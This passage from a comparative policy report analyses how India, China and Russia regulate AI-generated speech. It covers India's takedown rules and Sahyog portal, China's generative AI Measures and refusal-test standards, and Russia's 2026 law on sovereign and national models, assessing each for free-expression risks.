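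The advisory did not define bias, so an official could have applied the term to an unflattering answer as easily as to a discriminatory one. The term "unreliable" was no clearer, since every language model makes mistakes. Under the permission requirement, an official could have kept a model off the market without identifying an unlawful answer.

Start-ups and investors objected, and Chandrasekhar said the requirement was meant for large platforms. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the demands for permission and a report but kept the wording on bias and elections. It asked companies to label models that might be unreliable.

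No court ruled on either version. Lawyers doubted that the advisories were binding, because nothing in the IT Act creates a licence for AI models, but a company with many Indian users might comply anyway. On 12 March, Google said it was restricting the election questions that Gemini would answer in India. It had already announced similar restrictions in December 2023, ahead of the 2024 elections, so the timing doesn't establish whether the minister's complaint made a difference.

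### Sahyog and X's lawsuit

In October 2024 the Home Ministry launched Sahyog ("cooperation" in Hindi), an online portal that central ministries, state governments and police forces can use to send platforms removal notices under Section 79(3)(b). The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group quoted by Human Rights Watch, expected Sahyog to become "the primary censorship tool" because it is faster than the Section 69A process and involves no hearing or independent committee.

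X refused to join the portal and sued in the Karnataka High Court. According to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*, X argues that Section 79(3)(b) doesn't let officials issue blocking orders on their own, and that they must use Section 69A and follow its safeguards. If X is right, Sahyog lets officials avoid those safeguards by using a different section of the same Act.

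Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed the case in September 2025. He ruled that social media needs regulation and described Sahyog as an instrument of public good that let platforms and the state work together against online crime. He held that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an earlier set of rules and did not determine how to interpret the 2021 rules. He also held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the free speech guarantee in Article 19, which belongs to Indian citizens.

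The last point leaves a gap in protection. X receives the notices, but under this ruling it can't invoke free speech against them. Indian users can, but they may never see the notice that led to a post's removal. DigiPub News India Foundation, an association of Indian news publishers, has also appealed against the ruling.

A month later, the government amended the rules again to regulate these notices. Digital India, a government programme, says the changes added safeguards to make removals "transparent, proportionate and accountable". *IT Act & Rules*, guidance from the ministry (MeitY), says a notice must give reasons and come from an authorised officer who is at least a deputy inspector general, a senior police rank. Human Rights Watch says the same amendment formalised Sahyog. Higher-ranking officers may make fewer careless demands, but they still work for the government that a post may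 criticise.

Police may not always follow the new requirement. *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’* (Singh, 2026) reports freelance journalist Sachin Gupta's account of two notices against his posts on X. He said that inspectors, who are several ranks lower than the rule requires, had sent both notices, and that senior officers in both districts knew nothing about them.

The Supreme Court suspended four High Court cases about Sahyog on 22 July 2026. Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026) explains that the government wants the Supreme Court itself to decide whether Section 79(3)(b) is valid. A single ruling would avoid contradictory decisions, but officials can keep using the portal because the order suspended only the lawsuits. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* reports that the Bombay High Court postponed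 Kamra's challenge to the portal indefinitely after noting that order.

The Gujarat High Court directed X to join Sahyog. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X asked the court on 14 August to modify that direction.

### Labels and a three-hour deadline

The amendment of 10 February 2026, which took effect ten days later, added AI-generated media to the rules for the first time. It defines "synthetically generated information" as audio or visual material that someone has created or altered with a computer so that it appears real. The material must also depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event".

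According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), the definition excludes good-faith editing such as colour correction; ordinary documents and teaching materials that don't create a false record; and changes that only improve accessibility or translation. A cartoon of a minister is also excluded because nobody would mistake it for a recording, but a realistic video of the same minister laughing outside a closed hospital is probably covered, even if it is satire.

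Companies that offer tools for making such media must use technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful material. This includes sexual images of children, intimate images made without consent, false documents, and material on obtaining explosives or weapons. It also includes false depictions of people or events that are likely to deceive. The ministry's guidance gives fabricated recordings of riots, attacks and election violence as examples.

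Realistic material that isn't banned must carry a clear label and permanent metadata, information stored in the file that helps trace where it came from. Companies are not allowed to offer a way to remove either. Platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India must also ask users whether an upload is synthetic and check the answer before publishing it.

The ministry relaxed one requirement after consultation. Courtbook's *Indias New IT Rules 2025* (2025) reproduces the October 2025 draft, which required a label to cover at least 10 per cent of an image. The final rule sets no fixed size, so satire and art can carry a smaller label.

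The same amendment cut the time platforms have to obey a court or government removal order from 36 hours to three. The new limit applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI produced it. For complaints about nudity, impersonation and similar material, the deadline fell from 24 hours to two.

Three hours is little time to check an order. Meta restricted more than 41,000 pieces of content in India between July and December 2025, according to Singh. Spread evenly, that is about 28 every three hours. Some posts would be easy to judge, but checking a claim that a minister took a bribe could require a lawyer, a translator and local court records. A company can remove the post first and investigate later, but by then the election debate may be over.

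In *Regulating Artificially Generated Media*, an analysis for an Indian intellectual property blog, law student Nanda (2026) worries mainly that companies will rely on automated tools. These tools often misread parody and may handle some of India's languages badly. Nanda also objects that the rules don't define a "false" document and require only that a depiction be likely to deceive, without proof of harm.

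Another provision may require a company to reveal the identity of the user who made the material to a victim who complains, in accordance with applicable law. This could help a woman find out who made a sexual deepfake of her, but a politician who appears in a satirical video could also claim to be a victim. Nanda points out that the rule itself does not provide for a judge or official to review the disclosure.

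### The rules proposed in spring 2026

MeitY published a further draft on 30 March 2026 that would require platforms to follow the ministry's advisories, clarifications, guidelines and similar instructions to keep their safe harbour. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) describes the changes as "clarificatory and procedural" and says they would improve legal certainty.

The Gemini episode suggests the effect could be much larger. In March 2024, a company could ask which law required it to get permission for an "unreliable" model. Under the proposed rules, a company that counted as an intermediary could lose its safe harbour for ignoring the same advisory. The ministry could then change what platforms must do about political content without amending the rules again.

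The draft would also apply the code of ethics for news publishers to ordinary users who post about current affairs. Courts had already suspended parts of that code's enforcement against publishers. A committee of officials could review posts that the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting referred to it, and recommend anything from an apology to removal. Someone who posted a photograph of a closed hospital could therefore have to answer to officials under rules written for news publishers.

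As last reported, these were still proposals. Open Magazine's *India's New IT Rules 2026 Focus on AI Content, Takedowns, and Oversight* (2026) described them as a draft in April, when the consultation was still open. Mondaq's *Tightening the Safe Harbour*, a legal commentary, discusses them as if they were already law, so readers can easily confuse them with the February amendment, which is in force.

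### Protection from deepfakes and the blocking of critics

The government has good reasons to regulate synthetic media. Fraudsters can copy a relative's voice to ask for money, and a sexual deepfake can reach a victim's family and employer within hours. Fabricated footage of an attack on a temple or mosque could start violence before anyone has checked it. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, defended the rules in parliament in August 2026 as a response to synthetic media technologies, according to Prokerala's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

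The two-hour deadline for removing intimate images is easy to defend because a victim can identify an image of herself, and every hour online may add to the harm. The three-hour deadline is harder to defend because it also covers authentic posts that are unlawful only in an official's opinion. Removing those posts quickly prevents less harm, and a mistake is more likely to suppress criticism.

Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities have used their powers to block scores of posts critical of the government, particularly of Modi. Since February 2026, X has told scores of users that it blocked their posts in India. Many of the posts were satire or came from opposition politicians. X also suspended several accounts, mainly for criticising or mocking Modi or his party's government.

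This is strong evidence that officials use removal powers against critics, but it can't show how often. The government keeps its orders secret, and politicians and comedians are more likely to publicise a blocked post than victims of sexual deepfakes are. Meta's total for late 2025 was nearly three times that of a year earlier, but it doesn't separate fraud from satire. If the government published its orders with private details removed, outsiders could count how many targeted each.

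Some posts are hard to judge even when all the facts are known. One of Gupta's posts showed a Hindu activist announcing that he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary. Another showed Hindu pilgrims blocking a highway, and police said the post promoted violence. Such videos can inflame religious tension, but they can also warn the public and show whether the police are doing their job. Gupta told Singh that officials should act against people who use hate speech rather than those who report it. A narrower order could target a call to violence and leave news coverage of it online.

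### Which of the rules apply to chatbots

| Measure | Effect on a chatbot | Present position |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-check unit, 2023 | Indirect: would have covered answers that users posted on platforms | Bombay High Court struck it down; appeal pending |
| AI advisories, March 2024 | Direct: named large language models | Permission demand withdrawn; no court ruling |
| Section 79(3)(b) notices through Sahyog | Covers answers posted publicly, such as Grok's on X | Karnataka court upheld the portal; challenges suspended |
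| Synthetic media rules, February 2026 | Direct for realistic images, sound and video; mostly excludes text | In force |
| Draft rules, March 2026 | Could make AI advisories a condition of safe harbour | Reported as a draft in April |

The February amendment therefore treats a chatbot's video and text output differently. If a user asks for a realistic video of a minister, the company has to filter the request and label the result. If the user asks for a text-only protest leaflet, these duties probably don't apply. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, thinks text alone may fall outside the definition unless it creates a false document or electronic record. A fake notice from the election authority could fall under that exception, but a leaflet blaming the government for closed hospitals would not.

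It is less clear whether the older rules cover a chatbot's private answers. Nanda explains that the IT Act treats an intermediary as a conduit for other people's information, and that an intermediary has safe harbour only if it doesn't select or modify what it transmits. A chatbot generates its answers, so the company behind it may have no safe harbour to lose. That would weaken the government's usual threat to remove safe harbour, but the company would also be more exposed to prosecution, because a court could treat the answer as the company's own statement.

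## State security and official values: China's generative AI measures

Indian law leaves it unclear whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes, but Article 9 of China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services makes the company responsible as the producer of the content. Article 4 sets rules for chatbots' answers that protect people's privacy and forbid discrimination, and that also require companies to uphold the official values of the Communist Party.

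The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other agencies, including the Ministry of Public Security. They took effect on 15 August 2023. *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) describes them as the world's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or video.

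### The five clauses of Article 4

The first clause begins with a duty to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", in AGORA's English translation of the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The Party has promoted these twelve values since 2012: prosperity, democracy, civility, harmony, freedom, equality, justice, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Few people would object to them, but a developer can't work out from them what a chatbot may write. Someone who wanted a leaflet about closed hospitals could appeal to democracy and justice. An official who wanted to stop it could appeal to harmony and patriotism, and in a one-party state the official's reading will usually prevail.

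The same clause then lists prohibited content, some of which many countries also restrict, such as advocating terrorism or promoting ethnic hatred. Other items are political. China's constitution makes the Party's leadership the defining feature of the socialist system, so a leaflet calling for competitive elections could count as inciting people to overturn that system, even if it rejected violence. The ban on "undermining national unity and social stability" could cover a peaceful argument about Taiwan's status as well as a call to riot.

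The wording of the ban on "harming the nation's image" comes closest to political control, because a true statement can damage a country's image, often more than a false one. For example, if the government has closed 40 hospitals, a leaflet that accurately lists them would embarrass it.

The clause also forbids "fake and harmful information", which seems narrower than a ban on everything false. But the Measures don't say who decides whether a claim is false. If officials accept a ministry's denial as proof that a claim is false, the clause enforces the government's version of the facts.

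Clause two requires companies to prevent discrimination by race, ethnicity, faith, nationality, region, sex, age, profession or health, from the design of an algorithm to its use. This covers "bias" in the sense of unequal treatment, such as a hiring model marking down applicants from a poor province. The list doesn't include political opinion, so a chatbot that writes leaflets for the government's supporters but refuses to write them for its critics doesn't clearly break the rule.

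The remaining clauses would look ordinary in most countries. Companies must respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and may not use their data or algorithms to compete unfairly. They must not endanger anyone's physical or mental health or violate rights to privacy, reputation and personal information, so a person a chatbot falsely calls a criminal would have grounds for complaint. They must take effective measures to make their services more transparent and their output more accurate.

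### What changed between April and July 2023

The CAC had published a stricter draft for comment on 11 April 2023. DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) is an English translation of that draft.

| Subject | April draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing and using generative AI, as well as offering it to the public | Only services offered to the public in mainland China |
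| Assessment before launch | Every public service | Services able to influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Training data | Companies must ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Companies must take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Output | Must be "true and accurate" | Companies must take effective measures to increase accuracy |
| Prohibited output | Retrain the model within three months to stop it recurring | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
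| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None in the Measures themselves; penalties in other laws still apply |

The draft measures would have made companies guarantee that AI-generated content was "true and accurate", which nobody knows how to do. A company whose chatbot gave the wrong date for a treaty would have broken the rule. Under the final text, the company has to show that it took effective steps to reduce such errors. The International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services* links the change to criticism of the draft requirement.

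Companies provided some of that criticism. Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, attribute several changes to feedback from legal experts, state-linked research institutes and firms such as Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. The final version also contains three new articles in favour of innovation. Under the narrower scope, a university laboratory can now experiment with a model, and a bank can use one internally, without following the Measures. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) interpreted the looser rules as an acknowledgement that China had to compete for leadership in AI.

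Industry won concessions on accuracy, deadlines and fines, but the state kept broad powers over political speech. Although the final text dropped a ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", it added language on national security and interests, the nation's image and social stability.

### Who has to file

Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but a public chatbot that can write petitions and leaflets very plausibly qualifies. The wording fits research, cited by Liu and colleagues, suggesting that Chinese censors worry most about messages that could lead people to act together.

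The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial branch (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026). Under the 2024 technical standard, the company can test the service itself or hire an outside assessor, and it records whether the service meets each requirement. If the service falls short, the company must explain why and how it plans to comply.

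At least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, normally sign an in-house report. This gives managers a personal reason to be cautious, because if the chatbot later embarrasses the government, the report will show who vouched for it.

Companies have reason to treat "filing" as permission to launch rather than a formality. Sun and Zeng note a report that eleven companies had "received approval" by early September 2023. The Library of Congress (2023) also reads the final text as requiring qualifying services to apply to the CAC for an assessment, although the translated text requires only that they carry one out under state rules. If a foreign service breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the CAC ask other agencies to take technical measures, which can include blocking it.

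An app that only connects to a model that has already completed a filing has the easier route of registering with the local CAC. It must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number. A small company's writing app can therefore reach the market quickly, but it starts with whatever refusals a larger company has trained into the model.

The system has not kept most developers out. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counted 748 filed services and 435 registered apps by the end of 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) put the totals at 1,245 and 955 by 31 October 2026. These figures omit companies that gave up or never applied, and they don't cover what successful applicants removed from their models to pass.

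### How "the nation's image" becomes a list of keywords

To train a model to avoid "harming the nation's image", a developer needs examples, filters and a passing score. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, supplied these in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, succeeded it on 1 November 2025 and is available in English translation as the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft the new standard.

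Both versions list 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations and seven are violations of personal rights. The other two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. Neither version lists the twelve core socialist values. A model violates them if it produces one of eight kinds of prohibited content, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. Developers therefore test whether a model avoids prohibited content, not whether it promotes values such as justice or friendship.

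Checks start with the training data. Before a company collects text from a website or dataset, it must examine a random sample. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a category that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the company can't use the source. Suppose a foreign news site has 10,000 articles, and 600 of them contain criticism that a cautious reviewer thinks would harm China's image. The company would have to reject the whole site, including the other 9,400 articles. State media are much less likely to fail such a check, so the rule can increase their share of the training data.

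The 2024 document also prohibited training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The 2025 standard omits this clause, but much of the blocked material would probably fail the 5 per cent check anyway.

Companies must then filter all the remaining data. The standard's reference methods include a library of at least 10,000 keywords, with at least 200 for each type of violation of core socialist values and 100 for each form of discrimination. These minimums account for only 2,500 keywords, so the company decides what most of the library covers. The company should update the library at least once a week, often enough to catch a new type of fraud or the name of a new protest.

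Developers also use the 31 risks in post-training. Workers label sample answers as safe or unsafe, and a reviewer must approve every safety label. To test the trained model, developers write a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky answers.

The standard sets pass marks for each stage:

| What testers check | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable | No more than 160 unacceptable items |
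| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable | No more than 2 in 100 unacceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable | No more than 100 unacceptable answers |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 285 refusals out of 300, or 475 out of 500 |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refusals out of 300, or 25 out of 500 |

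The standard also asks companies to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". Scientific knowledge is a sensible way to judge medical advice, but mainstream perception is a poor measure of political accuracy, especially where the state controls the press. Claims that newspapers are forbidden to print rarely become mainstream, even when the evidence for them is good.

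Users can also face consequences. Under the 2024 document, companies were supposed to take measures such as suspending service when someone entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. The new standard lets each company set and announce its own limit. Article 14 of the Measures also requires companies to keep records of users' illegal activities and report them. Someone who rephrases a request for a protest leaflet several times could lose access to the chatbot and be reported to the authorities.

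### Questions that a model must refuse or answer

For the refusal tests, a company writes two banks of at least 500 questions each. The first contains questions the model must refuse, with at least 20 on each violation of core socialist values and each form of discrimination. The second contains questions the model must answer, covering China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs (people the state honours for dying for the country), as well as gender, age, occupation and health.

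The state also uses the must-answer bank to penalise excessive refusal. A developer could pass the must-refuse test by making its model decline everything about China, but the model would then fail the must-answer test. The government wants a chatbot that can help a pupil with history homework, explain how the legislature works and promote Chinese culture, while refusing questions on selected subjects. A useful product also keeps users away from foreign chatbots that the government can't control as easily.

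The 5 per cent limit works like the penalty for wrongful refusal in the earlier calculation, but it covers only the questions in the must-answer bank. The company writes those questions, so it can put "How does China's legislature work?" in the must-answer bank and "Should voters be able to remove the Communist Party?" in the must-refuse bank.

The limit on refusals doesn't protect every subject, even within the must-answer bank. If a bank of 500 questions contains the minimum of 20 about China's political system, a model could refuse all 20 and still pass, because the 5 per cent limit allows 25 refusals. The test also counts only refusals, so an evasive answer or an official slogan could count as a success.

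Companies have a reason to exceed the pass marks because the test questions are sampled at random. A model that refuses 95 per cent of all must-refuse questions would fall short of the required 285 refusals in about 43 per cent of random 300-question samples, while one that refuses 98 per cent would almost never fail. A careful developer will therefore train the model to refuse more of the must-refuse questions, and answer more of the must-answer ones, than the standard requires.

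Many real requests don't resemble the questions in either bank. A request for a leaflet about closed hospitals, for example, is neither a call to overthrow the state nor a neutral question about China's geography. Under the main text of the 2025 standard, companies should have their models refuse only "obviously extreme" questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content, and answer all others, so a model should write the leaflet. A company that fears official anger may still make its model refuse, and audits of Chinese models are a better guide than the standard to how models handle such requests.

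The 2025 standard also weakened the formal status of the refusal tests by moving the 95 and 5 per cent limits, which were in the main text of the 2024 document, to an appendix marked "for reference". Its main text still requires at least 90 per cent of answers to be free of the listed risks. An editorial note to the English translation questions how far the stricter requirements can be enforced, given the fierce competition among Chinese AI companies. These requirements still matter in practice because the standard supports the filing process, and a company that departs from its methods risks delaying its launch.

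### Labels, companion chatbots and the 2026 campaign

Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video in China have had to carry visible or embedded identifiers. China Daily (2026) reports that material published online needs both a visible label and hidden metadata "for tracing responsibility". The metadata could help investigators identify a fraudster or the source of a written protest leaflet. Such a leaflet is more exposed in China than in India, where the rules mostly don't cover text.

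The CAC published a batch of cases about unlabelled AI content on 12 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms*. In April it took action against three ByteDance services: the video editor Jianying, the app Maoxiang and the website Jimeng AI. Reuters' *China's cyberspace regulator warns ByteDance apps, website over AI-content labelling* (2026) says the authorities ordered corrections and penalised those responsible, without giving details.

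Regulators have also acted against unassessed or fraudulent services. In 2024 the CAC's Chongqing branch summoned a small studio that had offered ChatGPT without a safety assessment, Tech Edition reported. The market regulator fined a Shanghai company 62,692.70 yuan, about $9,000, for charging users of a service that posed as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT, according to Sia.az's *China fines firms for fake ChatGPT and DeepSeek services*. The fine protected consumers and would be unremarkable in almost any country. The Chongqing case is more ambiguous, because the assessment the studio avoided covers political content as well as safety.

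A much larger campaign began in April 2026. According to *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and took down nine open-source datasets during the campaign's first phase. They targeted models without a filing, weak content filters, missing labels and data poisoning (planting material in training data to corrupt a model). Huawei responded by checking AI filings in its app store. The developer Zhipu built a review system to catch conversations in which a user's intention changes over several messages.

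By September, the second phase had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and penalised over 49,000 accounts. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) adds that the companies behind Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, four leading chatbots, had tightened their review of training material and output.

Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) lists the CAC's published examples in seven groups, none of which is labelled political. Several involve clear harm, such as fake footage of disasters, the impersonation of public figures for profit, and disturbing videos aimed at children. Others cover violent or vulgar content, fake online activity by automated accounts, and AI characters with sexual dialogue.

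The CAC punished accounts that used AI to make videos altering classic novels, including *Journey to the West*, and changing their heroes' personalities. These parodies may be tasteless, but they don't defraud or endanger anyone, and punishing them doesn't seem to protect the government from criticism. The cases suggest that officials also use AI rules to enforce a view of culture.

China has continued to add laws and regulations on AI. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, and Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) describes its new Article 20 as the legal foundation for AI regulation. Article 20 requires the state to improve AI ethics and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, which gives officials a general mandate without defining new limits on speech. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* reports three further developments in July 2026,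 covering ethics, AI agents and chatbots that imitate people.

Like Article 4, the measures on human-like chatbots combine user protections with state security requirements. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*, companies may not offer children virtual partners or relatives, and must provide a mode for minors with time limits and parental controls. The same measures prohibit content that endangers national security or spreads rumours. A company that offers companion chatbots to adults must therefore also decide which political conversations count as rumours.

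### Consumer protection and "censorship by design"

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) call the Chinese system "censorship by design" in *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*. China ranked last in their comparison of how well six jurisdictions' AI rules protect free expression. Ge Chen, who wrote the study's China chapter, argues that the rules effectively require developers to exclude data the Party considers politically sensitive. Vague terms such as "social order" and "social morality" give officials and courts wide discretion.

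The technical standard supports much of this argument. It turns political prohibitions into keyword lists, required refusals and checks on training data, so the restrictions take effect before a user asks anything. Chen's point about data describes the aim better than the likely result. The checks allow some prohibited material and no filter catches every critical sentence, so a model may learn about a subject and still refuse to discuss it.

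Supporters can reply that most of the Measures address real harms. China has 602 million generative AI users, and people there made more than 2 billion audio and video clips with AI in 2025, by China Daily's count. At that scale, even rare cases of fraud, panic or discrimination could affect many people. On this view, social stability means people can trust what they see and go about their lives safely.

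The rules also leave room for industry. Wang Liming, a Chinese legal scholar whom Zou and Zhang cite, thinks the greatest danger to China is falling behind technologically. The relaxed accuracy duties, the exemption for private research and the limit on refusals are all consistent with that concern. Zou and Zhang add that companies, academics and journalists have influenced China's AI rules, so the process is less top-down than some outsiders assume.

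This is good evidence against treating every clause as censorship. Neither the fine for the fake ChatGPT service nor parental controls have anything to do with political speech. But the published cases can't establish how much political control there is, because the CAC chooses which ones to publish. Prior restraint could also work very well and produce hardly any political cases, since a chatbot's refusal to write a leaflet leaves no post to delete and no account to punish.

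The stability argument also doesn't fully justify a rule about the nation's image. Such a rule protects the government even when footage of a disaster is real, and a ban on fake disaster footage would be enough to deal with the fakes.

### Which clauses would pass the three-part test

China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it, so the three-part test can be used to assess its rules but is not a treaty obligation. Most of Article 4's consumer protections would probably pass if they stood alone. The duties on privacy, personal information and intellectual property protect other people's rights, and other Chinese laws give them more detail. The duty to prevent discrimination would pass when it applies to decisions about jobs, loans or services, but it would need clearer limits before it could justify refusing a historical or religious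 discussion that offends someone.

The accuracy clause is also fairly safe, because it requires effective measures and doesn't ban false statements outright. A company can comply by showing its sources or correcting a wrong dose in medical advice. The clause would become much more dangerous if regulators measured political accuracy by "mainstream perception".

A rule protecting reputation would pass when applied to a private person whom a chatbot falsely accuses of theft. To protect a minister's reputation, the law would also need to allow true statements and tolerate honest mistakes. Visible labels on realistic fake videos would probably pass because they inform viewers without removing anything. Hidden metadata would need separate safeguards to prevent it from being used to identify critics.

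Several prohibitions have a permitted aim but need narrower wording. Preventing terrorism and ethnic hatred is legitimate, but "extremism" needs a definition that excludes peaceful dissent. A ban on obscenity can protect children without preventing adults from writing novels. The ban on "fake and harmful information" could cover a false evacuation order that endangers people, provided an independent court can examine whether the order was false and what harm it was likely to cause.

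The bans on subversion and separatism could be justified only if they were limited to speech with a direct and immediate connection to a specific threat, such as a call for an armed attack. As written, they can also cover a peaceful demand for elections or regional independence. The "social stability" rule is too vague for a developer to know in advance which outputs it forbids.

The duty to uphold core socialist values is not a valid restriction on speech, because it makes a political doctrine binding without saying what compliance requires. The ban on harming the nation's image would be invalid even if officials defined it precisely, since protecting a government or country from embarrassment is not a permitted aim.

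## Traditional values and approved models: Russia's AI law

Russia's AI law of July 2026 defines two kinds of approved model, offers privileges to their developers, and lets the government reserve some uses for these models. China requires companies to assess a public chatbot before launching it, but the Russian law has no such general requirement. Older offences cover much of what the law leaves out. Since 2019 Russians have risked fines for spreading false news, and since 2022 prison for spreading false information about the army.

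### From the March draft to the July law

The Ministry of Digital Development opened a consultation on its first draft of the AI law on 18 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Digital Development opened consultation on draft Law*. The draft covered AI as a whole, including individual rights, liability and copyright. Andrew Osborn of Reuters reported that the authorities could have used it to ban or restrict foreign tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The ministry said its rules would "help protect citizens from covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms".

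Companies warned that the draft would raise costs and slow product launches. They also pointed out that no Russian model met its conditions for "sovereign" status, because all used foreign components and open datasets, as Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* reports. A presidential council on civil law found that some provisions contradicted the Civil Code, according to the law firm Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

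In June the government cut the bill from 21 articles to 13 and renamed it "On Supporting the Development of AI Technologies". The new version dropped the ban on cross-border AI, the liability rules and a category of "trusted" models for government and critical infrastructure. It also dropped the requirement that approved models be trained only on Russian data.

The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, held the first reading of the bill on 7 July and the other two on 8 July. Meduza's *Russia's State Duma passes law regulating AI* notes that the bill kept a clause on traditional values that companies had questioned. The upper house approved the bill on 17 July. President Vladimir Putin signed it on 26 July as Federal Law No. 243-FZ, and its general provisions took effect on 1 September.

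### Sovereign and national models

The law applies to "large foundation models", which have at least 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and can serve as a basis for many kinds of software. Kuteynikov and Popovets (2026), in *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability*, call the threshold crude because it includes fairly small models that run on local hardware. The definition also covers foreign models available to users in Russia.

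A developer can apply for either "sovereign" or "national" status. Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three conditions that both share:

- The Russian state, or Russian citizens with no other nationality, must control more than half the votes in the company.
- The company must process answers and store data in data centres that are in Russia and belong to a Russian entity.
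- The model must have confirmation that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

To qualify a model as sovereign, a Russian developer must also control it at every stage and be able to reproduce its whole development, including training. A national model can contain openly licensed foreign components if the Russian developer determines its essential characteristics.

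National status suits Russian companies because most of their models build on Chinese ones. Yandex, the country's main search company, started its Alice AI model from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen3, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). The state-controlled bank Sberbank says it trained GigaChat from scratch, though its engineers modelled the architecture on DeepSeek's. An industry source told the Russian news outlet RBC that Sberbank's model qualified for sovereign status and Yandex's for national status. A model that starts from Qwen's weights may also keep some of the refusals that Alibaba trained into Qwen.

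Developers of approved models get state support and easier access to government data. They can also train these models on copyrighted works without permission if they obtained copies lawfully or the works are openly available.

The government can also decide where organisations must use approved models. The bill's explanatory note mentions state information systems, but Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) warn in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the final list could be longer. Foreign models remain legal for other uses.

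Labelling is voluntary, unlike in China. Users may mark audio or visual material as AI-generated, and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must give them a way to do so. Fraudsters will leave the label off, so the rule gives viewers little protection. But officials can't use it to punish a satirist for posting an unlabelled video.

| Provision | Starting date | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
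| General principles, including respect for traditional values | 1 September 2026 | Officials who write AI rules |
| Sovereign and national status | 1 March 2027 | Developers who apply |
| Government power to reserve uses for approved models | 1 March 2027 | Organisations in the areas it chooses |
| Option to label AI content | 1 March 2027 | Model providers and large platforms |
| End of the exemption for systems already running in March 2027 | 1 September 2032 | Organisations in reserved areas that still use other models |

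The exemption applies only if an organisation processes and stores its data in Russia. The law also provides for liability, but the authorities had set no penalties by August, according to *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) by the law firm SL Legal.

### What the values clause requires

The law makes traditional values a general principle, a condition of approved status and a purpose of state support. Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, an analysis by a Ukrainian advocacy group, finds the principle in Article 4, which calls for "consideration of and respect for" these values alongside human rights. The condition is in Article 6. The state will support approved models partly to preserve the values, according to Firm.One's *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026), a law firm's commentary in Russian.

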